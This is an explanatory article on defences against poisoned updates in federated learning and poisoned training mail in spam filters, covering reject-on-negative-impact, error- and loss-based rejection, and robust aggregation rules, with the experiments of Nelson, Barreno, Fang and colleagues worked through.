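# Rejecting poisoned updates in federated learning by testing their effect on error or loss

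## Federated learning, poisoned updates and the idea of testing an update

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. The owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result, called an update, to a central server, which combines the updates into a shared global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind because what people type and photograph is good training material, and much of it is private.

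The server therefore depends on contributions whose origin it cannot check. Whoever controls a client can send a poisoned update, designed to damage the global model or to plant a chosen error in it. One family of defences tests each update on held-out examples, and the server rejects the update if it makes the model worse. The idea is older than federated learning. It began with a spam filter in 2008, under the name reject on negative impact (RONI). In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) adapted it to updates as error-rate-based rejection (ERR) and loss-function-based rejection (LFR).

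### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. In each round, the server picks some of the available clients. If the clients are phones, the ones picked are typically idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. The server sends them the current global model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each client then improves the model on its own examples by gradient descent. It computes the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, moves the parameters a small step the opposite way, and repeats. It then sends the changed parameters back to the server. The server averages the parameters it receives and uses the result as the global model for the next round.

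McMahan and colleagues weight the average by the amount of data each client holds:

w_new = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n_K/n)·w_K

Here w₁ to w_K are the models that the K clients return, n₁ to n_K are the numbers of examples each was trained on, and n is the total. A client with 600 of 1,000 examples has six times the influence of a client with 100. In some systems, clients send a gradient, or the difference between the old and new parameters, instead of a whole model. If every client takes one step of gradient descent, averaging the models gives the same result as averaging the gradients, so "update" can stand for any of these.

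The number of clients in federated learning varies widely. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds as typical for phones, out of a population that may run to billions. When the clients are organisations, there may be between two and a hundred, and most take part in every round. An attacker with a single phone may therefore get one chance to send a poisoned update, or none, while a dishonest hospital gets a chance in every round.

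By design, the server never sees the examples behind an update, so it cannot use the ordinary safeguard against bad training data, which is to inspect the data. The updates themselves can still reveal private information. McMahan and colleagues point out that the non-zero entries of a simple text model's gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. Some systems therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not any individual update. The server then cannot test updates individually.

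### Poisoned data and crafted updates

An attacker who controls a client can tamper with its training examples, for instance by relabelling every handwritten 1 as a 7, and then let the normal training program run. This is called data poisoning. In model poisoning, the attacker ignores the training program and writes the update directly. Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of update poisoning, since bad data does harm only through the update it produces. A defence that examines updates can therefore, in principle, catch both kinds of attack.

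Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single client able to write its update directly can force a weighted average of the updates to take any value. With n equally weighted clients and a desired result U, the attacker sends n·U minus the sum of everyone else's updates, so the others' updates cancel and the average is U. The attacker needs to know that sum. Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, observe that updates change little from one round to the next late in training, so the attacker can estimate the sum from the last change in the global model by subtracting his own part.

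Fang and colleagues compared how much data poisoning and crafted updates increase a model's error. They trained a simple classifier on 6,000 images of handwritten digits, spread over 100 clients, 20 of which the attacker held. For data poisoning, they assumed an attacker who knew every client's data, and they took ten days on a graphics card to produce 240 poisoned examples. Under plain averaging, these examples raised the error rate on test images from 0.10 to at most 0.15. Crafted updates raised it to 0.54, although this attacker knew only the data on his own 20 clients.

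### What the attacker is after, and what honest clients look like

An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy until the model is useless. A targeted attack causes chosen errors and leaves other predictions intact. It is called a backdoor if a particular feature of the input triggers the error. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them as birds. The trained model then works normally except on green cars with the mark. Papers use these terms loosely. *FL-CLEANER* (2025), in its survey of threats, equates targeted attacks with backdoor attacks and untargeted attacks with "Byzantine" ones.

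"Byzantine" has an older and wider meaning in the theory of distributed computing. A Byzantine client may send anything, whether because of a crash, a faulty memory chip or malice. In the worst case that theorists assume, such clients know the whole system, including the defence, and coordinate with each other.

The attacker's aim matters a good deal to a defence that tests updates. An untargeted attack cannot succeed without lowering general accuracy, which a test on ordinary examples measures, while a backdoor attacker tries to avoid lowering it.

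Honest clients can also send unusual updates, because their data differs. If training examples were distributed among clients at random, each client's data would be a fair sample of the whole, and a model that suited one client would tend to suit the rest. Such data is called IID (independent and identically distributed). Real clients' data is usually non-IID. One person's phone holds that person's vocabulary, and a clinic may see a single disease. In the formal definition of McMahan and colleagues, a non-IID client's average loss on its own data can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the loss over everybody's data. *Robust Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Malicious Attacks* (Alharbi, 2025) describes how this affects training. A client whose data leans towards one class sends gradients that emphasise that class and diverge from the shared objective. Its update may well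 make the global model worse at classes the client has never seen.

### Comparing updates with one another

The aggregation rule is the formula that combines many updates into one, and most early work on poisoning tried to find a safer rule than the mean. Suppose five clients each send a value for the same parameter: 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and, from an attacker, 50. The mean is 10.86, far above any value an honest client sent.

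The median rule takes the middle value of each parameter separately, here 1.1. The trimmed mean discards the few largest and few smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Discarding one value at each end gives about 1.17. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both rules and proved limits on how much a minority of Byzantine clients can harm the result, assuming IID data.

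Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, keeps one whole update and drops the others. For n clients of which at most f are Byzantine, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and selects the update with the smallest total. With f = 1 in the example, each update is compared with its two nearest neighbours, and Krum selects 1.0. Krum counts only near neighbours because, if it counted distances to all updates, some colluding clients could send remote values that shift the centre of the whole group, and another could place its update at that centre and be selected. Blanchard and colleagues prove a guarantee for Krum when 2f + 2 < n.

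These rules compare updates with one another, without running the model on any examples. They rely on the assumption that honest updates resemble each other and that poisoned ones stand out or are too few to matter. A careful attacker can make poisoned updates that don't stand out. In the digit experiment of Fang and colleagues, crafted updates raised the error rate from 0.23 to 0.85 under Krum, from 0.12 to 0.27 under the trimmed mean, and from 0.13 to 0.19 under the median.

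The alternative is to measure what an update does to the model. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues tried both approaches against the same attack, in which malicious clients trained a digit classifier to label 4s as 7s. The server drew ten of the 1,000 clients in each round. When 20% of the clients were malicious, the median, Krum and a check on model accuracy all worked well, and only a filter based on distance from the average update did badly. At 40%, the median failed too. The accuracy check and Krum still worked, and Krum needed much less computation and no test data.

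This is a good but not decisive result for testing updates. It also makes Krum look somewhat better than it is. With ten clients in a round (n = 10), the condition 2f + 2 < n allows at most three malicious clients (f = 3), but a 40% coalition has four in each round on average. Krum was therefore working outside its guarantee, and another attack might have produced a different result.

### Error rate, loss and the four choices

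Testing an update requires a validation set, a collection of examples with known correct labels that were not used in training. Two common scores on this set are the error rate and the loss. The error rate is the share of examples that the model classifies wrongly. The loss is a continuous measure of how wrong the model's predicted probabilities are. In its usual form, cross-entropy, the loss on one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label, and the loss on the validation set is the average over all examples. An update's impact is the change in either score that results from including it.

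An update can improve the error rate while making the loss worse. Suppose that, in a task with two classes, the current model labels an image of a 3 correctly with probability 0.9, and an update lowers this to 0.6. The model still labels the image as a 3, so the error rate does not change, but the loss on that image rises from 0.11 to 0.51. Suppose the same update raises the probability of the correct label on another image from 0.49 to 0.51. The model's label for that image changes from wrong to right, but the loss falls by only 0.04. Over the two images together, the error rate has improved and the loss has got worse, so whether a defence accepts the update depends on which score it uses.

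That is one of four choices that every test of this kind involves. Another is **which models to compare**. The server can aggregate all the updates, aggregate them again with one left out, and compare the two results. Or it can apply a single update to the global model from before the round and compare the model before and after. In the with-and-without version, an update has the same weight as in real use, which may be very small. Among a hundred equally weighted updates, each contributes a hundredth of the average. An update's score also depends on the other updates, so when attackers collude, the model without one colluder's update still contains those of the others. The before-and-after version avoids this by judging each update alone, but it can penalize an honest client with unusual data, whose update may help only in combination with others. Either way, the server has to evaluate at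 least one extra model per client per round, and Blanco-Justicia and colleagues count this extra computation among the method's main drawbacks.

The server can measure error rate or loss, and the better choice depends partly on which models it compares. On a validation set of 100 examples, the error rate can change only in steps of one percentage point. Two models that differ by a hundredth of one update will therefore often have exactly the same error rate, which gives the server no basis for ranking the clients. Their losses will nearly always differ, though a small difference may be noise.

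The simplest way to test an update is on a small validation set held by the server. That is a substantial assumption in federated learning, which exists for cases where the useful data is somewhere else. A set that the server has bought or collected may also lack the cases that some honest clients contribute. The clients have plenty of suitable data, but some of them may be attackers.

The last choice is the **cutoff**. The server can reject every update whose impact exceeds a threshold, or it can reject a fixed number of updates in every round, starting with those that have the largest impact. Fang and colleagues fix the number at c, an upper bound on how many clients the attacker controls, and assume that the server knows this bound. If the attacker controls fewer than c clients, or nobody is attacking, the server still discards c updates, so some of them come from honest clients. A threshold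 avoids this automatic loss, but it has to be chosen. With a threshold of zero, the server will reject many harmless updates that happened to score badly on one particular set of examples. A higher threshold accepts these updates but also lets an attacker do a little damage in each round.

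## Reject on negative impact in a spam filter, 2008 to 2010

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, devised RONI to protect an email filter. The suspect contributions were single emails, and the model was small enough to retrain to test each one. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an outsider could make the filter useless just by sending it mail, and proposed RONI as a remedy. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) tested a more careful version and measured its side effects.

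### How an outsider can retrain a spam filter

The filter was SpamBayes, a free program with over 700,000 downloads at the time. It learns from emails labelled as spam or legitimate, and it gives each word a score between 0 and 1. The raw score of a word w is

score(w) = N_H·N_S(w) / (N_H·N_S(w) + N_S·N_H(w))

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those that contain the word. If the training set has as many spam emails as legitimate ones, the score is the share of emails containing the word that were spam. SpamBayes moves the scores of rare words towards a preset value, then combines up to 150 of the most informative scores in a new email into one score for the message. By default, it classifies a message as legitimate if it scores 0.15 or less, as spam if it scores above 0.9, and as "unsure" otherwise.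 Too much unsure mail is nearly as bad as too many errors, because the user has to read through it.

Spam changes, so users regularly retrain the filter, perhaps weekly, on the mail they have received. Anyone who can email them can therefore add to the training set. Nelson and colleagues assume an attacker who writes the body of his emails but not the headers, and whose emails always enter the training set as spam. That label is correct because the emails are unsolicited, so a user who checks the labels will find nothing wrong.

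In a **dictionary attack**, each email contains a very long list of ordinary words. Suppose a filter has learned from 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate emails, and the word "plumber" appeared in five of the legitimate ones and in no spam. Its raw score is 0. After the filter trains on twenty dictionary emails as spam, the score is 0.80. A common word that appeared in 300 legitimate emails and 100 spam emails moves only from 0.25 to 0.28, so the attack works mainly by raising the scores of rare words. Nelson and colleagues used an English dictionary with 98,568 entries, but a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet newsgroups worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. Adding 101 emails with this list to a training set of 10,000 made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail as spam or unsure.

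In a **focused attack**, the attacker tries to block one future message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing a competitor's bid. He sends the customer spam containing the names of the competitor, its products and its employees, and the filter learns to associate those names with spam. In their experiment, the attacker sent 300 emails to an inbox of 5,000. When he guessed only 30% of the words in the target message, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. In federated learning terms, a dictionary attack is untargeted and a focused attack is targeted.

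The idea of poisoning a filter with common words dates back to at least 2004. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a report from that year by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to spam. In two tests, the share of emails marked as spam that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%.

It is less clear that spammers ever used the method. Mason (2008) wrote in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, that he had not seen such attacks in the four years since a very similar report. Nelson's doctoral dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), reprints several real emails that are made up of unrelated words and advertise nothing. They may have been attacks on his colleagues' filters, but he saw too few to poison a large commercial filter.

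Mason also suggested the simpler defence of limiting how many words the filter learns from each message. Dictionary emails are conspicuously long. In one experiment, 204 of them contained seven times as many words as the 10,000 original emails combined. Nelson replies that an attacker can split the dictionary across more, shorter emails, and that a strict limit would also make the filter learn less from ordinary mail. RONI measures what the filter learns from an email instead of judging the email by its appearance.

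### Training with and without one email

To test an email, Nelson and colleagues draw 20 emails at random from the mail available for training and train a filter on them. They train a second filter on the same 20 emails plus the tested one. Both filters classify a validation set of 50 other emails, and the difference in the number of errors is the tested email's impact. One random draw of 20 emails may be unrepresentative, so they repeat the procedure with five draws and average the results. If the tested email makes the filter significantly worse on average, they leave it out of the real training set.

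The training sets are small enough for a single email to have a measurable effect, since one email is nearly 5% of a set of 21.

Nelson and colleagues tried the procedure on 120 ordinary spam emails and on seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each variant. Every dictionary email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. Any cutoff between 4.4 and 6.8 therefore catches every attack email without flagging ordinary spam.

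This was a small experiment, and Nelson and colleagues called it preliminary. Half of the emails were spam, so each validation set contained about 25 legitimate messages. The most harmful ordinary spam email stopped the filter from correctly classifying more than a sixth of them, a large effect for an email not designed to do damage. The researchers also identified the gap after seeing the results for both groups, and did not test a cutoff fixed in advance. All the suspect emails were spam, so the experiment did not measure how often RONI would reject legitimate mail.

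A second defence in the same paper left the attack emails in the training set and recalculated the two score limits, 0.15 and 0.9, from the data. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so new limits might still separate them. With the new limits, the filter no longer marked any legitimate mail as spam. But it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox, so of the two defences only RONI left the filter usable.

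### A cutoff based on ordinary mail

The 2008 paper did not explain how to choose the cutoff when nobody knows which emails are attacks. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) notes that RONI's effectiveness depends on this choice. Barreno and colleagues set the cutoff by measuring how much ordinary emails change the filter and rejecting only emails that do far more damage.

They start with an inbox of about 1,000 emails, half of them spam, and set aside 25 legitimate and 25 spam emails as a calibration set. From the remaining 950 they draw three pairs of sets, each with 100 emails for training and 100 for validation (the "quiz set"). For each pair, they train a filter with and without the suspect email and record the change in the number of legitimate emails classified correctly and the change in the number of spam emails classified correctly. They average each change over the three pairs.

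They then put every email in the calibration set through the same procedure. This gives a typical range for each of the two changes, and the cutoff for each is

cutoff = median − 3 × standard deviation

They reject the suspect email if either of its average changes is below the corresponding cutoff. Suppose the calibration emails have a median effect of 0 on legitimate mail, with a standard deviation of 0.6 messages. The cutoff is then −1.8. If an email causes the filter to correctly classify one, two and three fewer legitimate messages on the three validation sets, its average change is −2, and RONI rejects it. If the decreases are one, two and two, the average is −1.67, and the email passes.

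The test is more sensitive when it measures accuracy on spam and legitimate mail separately. A dictionary attack makes the filter more likely to label any email as spam, so the filter catches more spam but misclassifies more legitimate mail. When attack emails built from the English dictionary made up 1% of the training data, the share of legitimate mail classified correctly fell from 97% to 66%, while the share of spam classified correctly rose from 80% to 98%. On a validation set with equal numbers of both, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 6.5 percentage points, compared with 31 points for legitimate mail alone.

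The calibrated test rejected every dictionary email. Each one's effect on the error rates was more than five standard deviations from the median, so a much more lenient cutoff would also have rejected them. Without RONI, the filter correctly classified only 47% of legitimate mail after the Usenet version of the attack, and 4.6% after a simulated attack containing every possible word. With RONI, it correctly classified 95% in every case.

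Barreno and colleagues also ran the test on 1,000 ordinary emails, with no attack. RONI wrongly rejected 2.8% of the legitimate emails and 3.1% of the spam, or about 30 emails in all. If the changes followed a normal distribution, the cutoff of three standard deviations below the median would reject about 0.1% of ordinary emails on each of the two counts, or less than 0.3% in total. The actual rate was ten times higher, which suggests that emails with an unusually bad effect are much more common in ordinary mail than a normal distribution would predict.

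To measure the effect of these false rejections, Barreno and colleagues trained one filter on all 1,000 emails and another on only those that RONI had accepted. The share of spam classified correctly rose from 80% to 87%. The share of legitimate mail classified correctly fell from 97% to 95% according to the paper's table, but from 98% to 95% according to its discussion. The difference is probably due to rounding, since the table shows that the first filter marked 0.0% of legitimate mail as spam and 2.5% as unsure, which leaves 97.5%. The same calculation for the second filter gives 95.1%, so the loss was about 2.4 percentage points. The second filter marked most of the affected emails as "unsure" and only 0.3% of legitimate mail as "spam".

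The improvement on spam surprised the authors. They suggest that some ordinary emails resemble attacks and confuse the filter more than they help it. If so, some of the false rejections were useful. The result is still mixed for the user, since losing a legitimate message usually matters more than seeing an extra piece of spam.

### Emails aimed at a single message

RONI did much worse against focused attacks. In 2008 it could not distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary ones. In 2010 it removed 7% of them when the attacker had guessed 10% of the target's words, and 25% when he had guessed every word. The table shows what happened to the target messages in 35 such attacks, in which attack emails made up 1% of an inbox of about 1,000.

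| Share of the target's words guessed | Targets classified as legitimate without RONI | Targets classified as legitimate with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI can only measure damage to the emails in its validation sets, which may not resemble the target. If the attack emails name a competitor and its products, the filter will treat those names as signs of spam, but an email about a staff meeting that contains none of them will keep its classification. The meeting email may even look slightly more legitimate, because each extra spam email increases N_S in the formula for a word's score, which lowers the scores of words absent from that spam email. Nelson observed this effect in his experiments.

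RONI catches more of the better-informed attacks because the more words the attacker guesses, the more likely some of them also occur in the validation emails. Catching more of these attacks gives little protection, because they are also the most effective. When the attacker guessed every word, the attack still kept 79% of the targets from being recognised as legitimate.

Nelson's dissertation describes another targeted attack, called pseudospam. The attacker sends harmless-looking text under the same kind of header that he will later use for advertising, hoping users will label it as legitimate. When such emails made up 1% of the training set, the filter failed to recognise more than 80% of the attacker's later spam, compared with about 10% without the attack. Other mail was hardly affected. Nelson gives no RONI results for pseudospam, but a validation set of other people's mail would probably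 show little damage from it either.

A larger random sample of mail would solve the problem only if it happened to include messages like the target. To include such messages deliberately, the defender would have to know what the attacker wanted to block. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of data poisoning, accordingly lists RONI among the defences against indiscriminate attacks. Even with a suitable validation set, RONI can miss a group of emails that do harm only in combination, because it tests emails one at a time.

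### Computation, trusted mail and new kinds of spam

Testing every email made training about a hundred times slower in the experiments of Barreno and colleagues. For each suspect email, they updated several small filters and had each one classify 100 messages. They had not optimised their program or run the tests in parallel, so a better implementation would reduce the delay. But SpamBayes takes very little computation to train, since it mostly counts words, and retraining a large neural network for every example would take far more. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) criticises RONI for needing too many samples and for not specifying how to choose the subsets of data on which to test an example. In federated learning the clients have already done the training, so a server that applies RONI to their updates only needs to combine and evaluate models.

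The test also requires mail that the defender can trust. Attack emails in the calibration set increase the standard deviation and make the cutoff more lenient, and those in the small training sets damage the filter before the test begins. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) points out that clean data may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a defender with plenty of it could train on that data alone. The second point is weaker for a spam filter, because a thousand trusted emails were enough to run RONI, but a filter trained only on them would become outdated as spam changed.

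RONI can also slow down this adaptation. A new kind of spam may look unlike earlier spam and somewhat like some of the legitimate mail in the training set. If a user labels it correctly but the small filter trained on it makes more errors on the old mail, RONI rejects an example that the spam filter needed. Barreno and colleagues say this may or may not matter in practice, but they did not measure it. Their experiments could not have settled the question, because they drew the training, validation and test emails from one collection, the TREC 2005 corpus, so the validation emails were representative of the test emails. They leave open whether RONI is worth using, which they expect to depend on the defender's resources and the risk of attack.

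## Rejection by error rate and by loss: the 2020 experiment

A server can adapt RONI to federated learning by comparing the aggregated model with and without one client's update. Fang and colleagues proposed this in the same 2020 USENIX Security Symposium paper as their crafted updates. They focused mainly on attacks, but in a short section on defences they defined ERR and LFR, tested them against two of their own attacks, and concluded that the field still needed better defences.

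### Leaving out one update at a time

The server holds a small validation set and knows c, an upper bound on the number of clients the attacker controls. In each round it does the following:

1. It combines all the updates with its usual aggregation rule, which may be the mean, the trimmed mean, the median or Krum. Call the result model A.
2. For each client, it applies the same rule to everyone else's updates. Call the result model B.
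3. It measures both models on the validation set. Under ERR, the client's impact is E_A − E_B, the difference in error rate. Under LFR, it is L_A − L_B, the difference in cross-entropy loss.
4. It discards the c updates with the largest impact and aggregates the rest into the new global model.

A positive impact means the model is worse with the update than without it. Fang and colleagues also tried a combination called Union, which discards every update that either ERR or LFR would discard. Union therefore removes between c and 2c updates per round.

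Model A is the same for every client, so the ranking depends only on model B. The server discards the updates whose removal gives the best models, even if every update improves the model.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the model has a single parameter w, the loss is (w − 1)², and four clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and, from an attacker, −3. The mean of all four is 0, so model A has a loss of 1. LFR leaves out each update in turn:

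| Update left out | Model B | Loss of B | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.30 | 1.69 | −0.69 |
| 1.0 | −0.33 | 1.78 | −0.78 |
| 1.1 | −0.37 | 1.87 | −0.87 |
| −3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | +1.00 |

With c = 1, the server discards −3 and the new global model is 1.0, the correct value. With c = 2, it also discards 0.9, an honest update with a clearly negative impact, and the new model is 1.05. That does little harm here because the honest updates are similar. The attacker also distorts the honest clients' scores. The update 1.0 is perfect on its own, but 1.1 gets a better score because it offsets a little more of the −3.

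### TRIM, the source of LFR

LFR adapts TRIM, a defence for regression models, which predict a number instead of a class. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), by Jagielski and colleagues, introduced TRIM. The method searches for a subset of the training points, of a size fixed in advance, and the model parameters that together give the lowest loss. It fits a model, keeps the points with the smallest residuals (the gaps between predicted and actual values), refits the model on those points, and repeats until the loss stops falling.

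If the same four numbers are data points and the model is a single constant, TRIM first fits all four points and gets a constant of 0. The absolute residuals are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 3, so with a subset size of three it keeps the honest points and refits the constant as 1.0. The point at −3 now has a residual of 4, and the same three points are still the closest, so the procedure stops.

TRIM needs no validation set because it computes the loss on the training points. It also re-evaluates every point after each refit, whereas LFR calculates each update's impact only once, while the poisoned updates are still part of the aggregate. Both TRIM and Fang and colleagues' LFR require someone to set in advance how much to discard. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) introduces iTrim, a variant of TRIM that estimates this amount from the data. On 26 poisoned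 datasets, iTrim consistently did better than TRIM, especially when the amount given to TRIM was far from the true amount.

### Two attacks and a hundred validation images

Fang and colleagues tested the defences on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The model was a logistic regression with one layer of weights and about 8,000 parameters. The attacker controlled 20 of the 100 clients, and all 100 took part in each of the 500 rounds. The data was moderately non-IID because they divided the clients into ten groups, one per digit, and gave each group about half of the images of its digit. They repeated every experiment 50 times and averaged the results.

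The attacker knew only the data and honest updates of his own 20 clients. He used them to estimate whether training was about to raise or lower each parameter, then pushed the parameter the other way. In a related test with a neural network, the estimate was right for 76% of the parameters.

He crafted his updates in one of two ways. In the Krum attack, he moved every parameter of the current global model by the same amount in the wrong direction, and looked for a large step that he expected Krum would still select. His other 19 clients sent models within a distance of 0.01 of that one, to give it close neighbours without sending exact copies, which the server could easily spot. In the trimmed-mean attack, he calculated the mean and standard deviation of each parameter over his own clients' honest updates. He then sent values three to four standard deviations from the mean on the wrong side,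 usually just outside the range of the honest values.

The validation set was a random sample of 100 test images. The table gives the final model's error rate on the test images.

| Aggregation rule | Attack | No defence | ERR | LFR | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | None | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Krum | Krum attack | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Krum | Trimmed-mean attack | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
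| Trimmed mean | None | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum attack | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed-mean attack | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Median | None | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Median | Krum attack | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Median | Trimmed-mean attack | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Against the trimmed-mean attack, LFR lowered the error rate from 0.23 to 0.12 under the trimmed mean and from 0.19 to 0.13 under the median, the same rates as with no attack. It helped only a little against the Krum attack on Krum, where the final model still misclassified 58% of the images. In seven cases, a defence raised the error rate by at least 0.02.

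Several features of the experiment favoured the defences. The server knew exactly how many clients were malicious. Its validation images came from the same source as the test images, which a real server could seldom arrange. The attacker designed his updates to get past an aggregation rule, without accounting for ERR or LFR. A stronger attacker, who knew every client's data, had raised the error rate under the undefended trimmed mean to 0.52, compared with 0.23 for the weaker attacker, but Fang and colleagues did not report how well the defences worked against the stronger one.

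### Why LFR saw what ERR missed

Fang and colleagues offer little explanation for the differences, but the arithmetic of the aggregation rules suggests one. Start with the plain mean. If x_i is the update under test and B is the mean of the other 99, then

A = (99·B + x_i) / 100, so A − B = (x_i − B) / 100

Including an update moves the model by only a hundredth of the distance between that update and the rest. Such a small move will rarely change the model's predicted label for any of the 100 validation images, and ERR detects no effect unless a predicted label changes.

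Suppose that including a crafted update changes the predicted label of one image in 1,000. The chance that none of the 100 validation images is affected is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, and in that case the update's impact on the error rate is exactly zero. Most updates would then tie, and the server would have to choose among them arbitrarily. If it discarded 20 of the 100 updates at random, it would remove four crafted ones on average, leaving 16 among 80, so the attacker's share would still be 20%. This is consistent with the weak effect of ERR under the trimmed mean, where the error rate fell only from 0.23 to 0.21.

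The loss registers much smaller changes than the error rate does, so it can pick up the influence of a crafted update even under the trimmed mean. A crafted value that is trimmed can still shift the result, because it changes which honest values are trimmed. In the earlier example of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and 50, the trimmed mean drops 0.8 and 50 and averages the rest to 1.17. Without the 50, it drops 0.8 and 1.4 and gives 1.05, which is closer to the honest average of 1.075.

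The trimmed-mean attack works this way on thousands of parameters at once. Leaving out one crafted update shifts most of the parameters very slightly in the right direction, and the effects on the loss add up. An honest update is high on some parameters and low on others, so its effects partly cancel. This would explain how LFR could find the 20 crafted updates even though hardly any of them changed a label on its own.

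A larger validation set would help ERR. With 10,000 images, the update in the example would change about ten labels instead of a tenth of one, and ties would be much less common. But a server with 10,000 labelled digits could train a decent digit classifier without any clients.

The size of the set matters for LFR because a change in loss on 100 images may reflect the peculiarities of those images, although comparing A and B on the same images removes some of this noise. *VARS-FL* (2026), a method for choosing which clients take part in training, similarly scores a client by comparing the validation loss before and after the client's update. When the researchers switched to a validation set with exactly 150 examples of every class, the final model's test loss hardly changed (0.489 instead of 0.494, averaged over three runs). They conclude that the mix of classes matters little, provided the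 set is large enough for changes in loss to stand out from sampling noise. Fang and colleagues had only about ten images of each digit, so their set may have been closer to the size at which noise hides these changes.

### Colluding updates under Krum

Krum selects a single update, which changes what leaving one out can reveal. With 100 clients and c = 20, it scores each update by the distances to its 78 nearest neighbours. A crafted update has 19 colluding updates very close to it, which add almost nothing to its score, so the score depends almost entirely on its distances to the nearest 59 honest updates.

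Suppose Krum selects a crafted update, and the resulting model A misclassifies 70% of the validation images. The server then leaves out each update in turn to measure its impact. If it leaves out an honest client's update, Krum will usually select the same crafted update again, so the honest client's impact is zero. The result is the same if it leaves out one of the 19 crafted updates that Krum did not select. If it leaves out the selected update, Krum selects one of the near-copies, which does almost as badly. All 100 updates therefore have an impact of about zero, even though model A performs so badly. A larger validation set or a finer measure of loss would not help much, because the crafted updates mask one another.

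The masking was evidently incomplete, since LFR lowered the error rate from 0.72 to 0.58. One possible reason is that Krum sometimes selects a crafted update by only a small margin. When any crafted update is left out, the others lose a close neighbour, so their Krum scores still include the same 59 distances to honest updates, while an honest candidate's score includes one fewer distance. If the margin is small, this could be enough for Krum to select an honest update instead. Every crafted update would then have a large positive impact, and LFR would discard all 20. In rounds where the margin was large, LFR would not detect them. Union did somewhat better, at 0.48, perhaps just because it discards more updates, but a model that gets almost half of the digits wrong is still useless.

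This kind of masking requires a rule that selects a single update. Under the mean, two identical attackers both remain visible. If a second attacker also sends −3 in the earlier example, the loss of model A rises to 2.56. Leaving out either attacker lowers the loss to 1.00, so each has an impact of +1.56.

The server could also avoid the masking by judging each update alone. Twenty bad models would then each get a bad score, even if they were similar to one another.

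### When the defence raises the error

Against the Krum attack, each of the three defences raised the error rates of the trimmed mean and the median. The trimmed mean's error rate rose from 0.15 without a defence to between 0.17 and 0.18, and the median's rose from 0.17 to between 0.19 and 0.21. Fang and colleagues attribute such increases to the removal of honest updates.

This can't be the whole explanation. Without an attack, ERR and LFR discarded 20 honest updates in every round and Union discarded up to 40, yet the error rate stayed the same to two decimal places. On a task this easy, the remaining updates could evidently make up for the discarded ones.

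A more likely cause is that discarding honest updates increases the attacker's share. If all 20 discarded updates are honest, the 20 crafted ones go from 20% of the updates to 25%. The Krum attack could well have this effect, because its updates have to stay fairly close to the honest ones for Krum to select them, so each does only modest damage under another rule. An update from an honest client that holds mostly images of one digit may raise the loss on the other nine by more than a crafted update does, and LFR would then discard the honest update first.

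ERR also raised the error rate of the median under the trimmed-mean attack, from 0.19 to 0.25. If ERR had chosen arbitrarily among tied updates, the attacker's share would have stayed about the same, so ERR probably discarded honest updates more often than chance would. Perhaps the few updates that changed a predicted label on the validation set came mainly from honest clients with unusual data.

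Fang and colleagues mention another drawback, which the experiment did not measure. The server will be slow to learn from the first clients that have a new kind of data, just as a spam filter using RONI is slow to learn new kinds of spam.

### What one round costs

With 100 clients, the server has to build 101 models in each round, one from all the updates and 100 that each omit one update. It runs each model on the validation set, discards the worst updates, and then aggregates once more. In the MNIST experiment, the server classifies 10,100 images per round, or about five million over 500 rounds.

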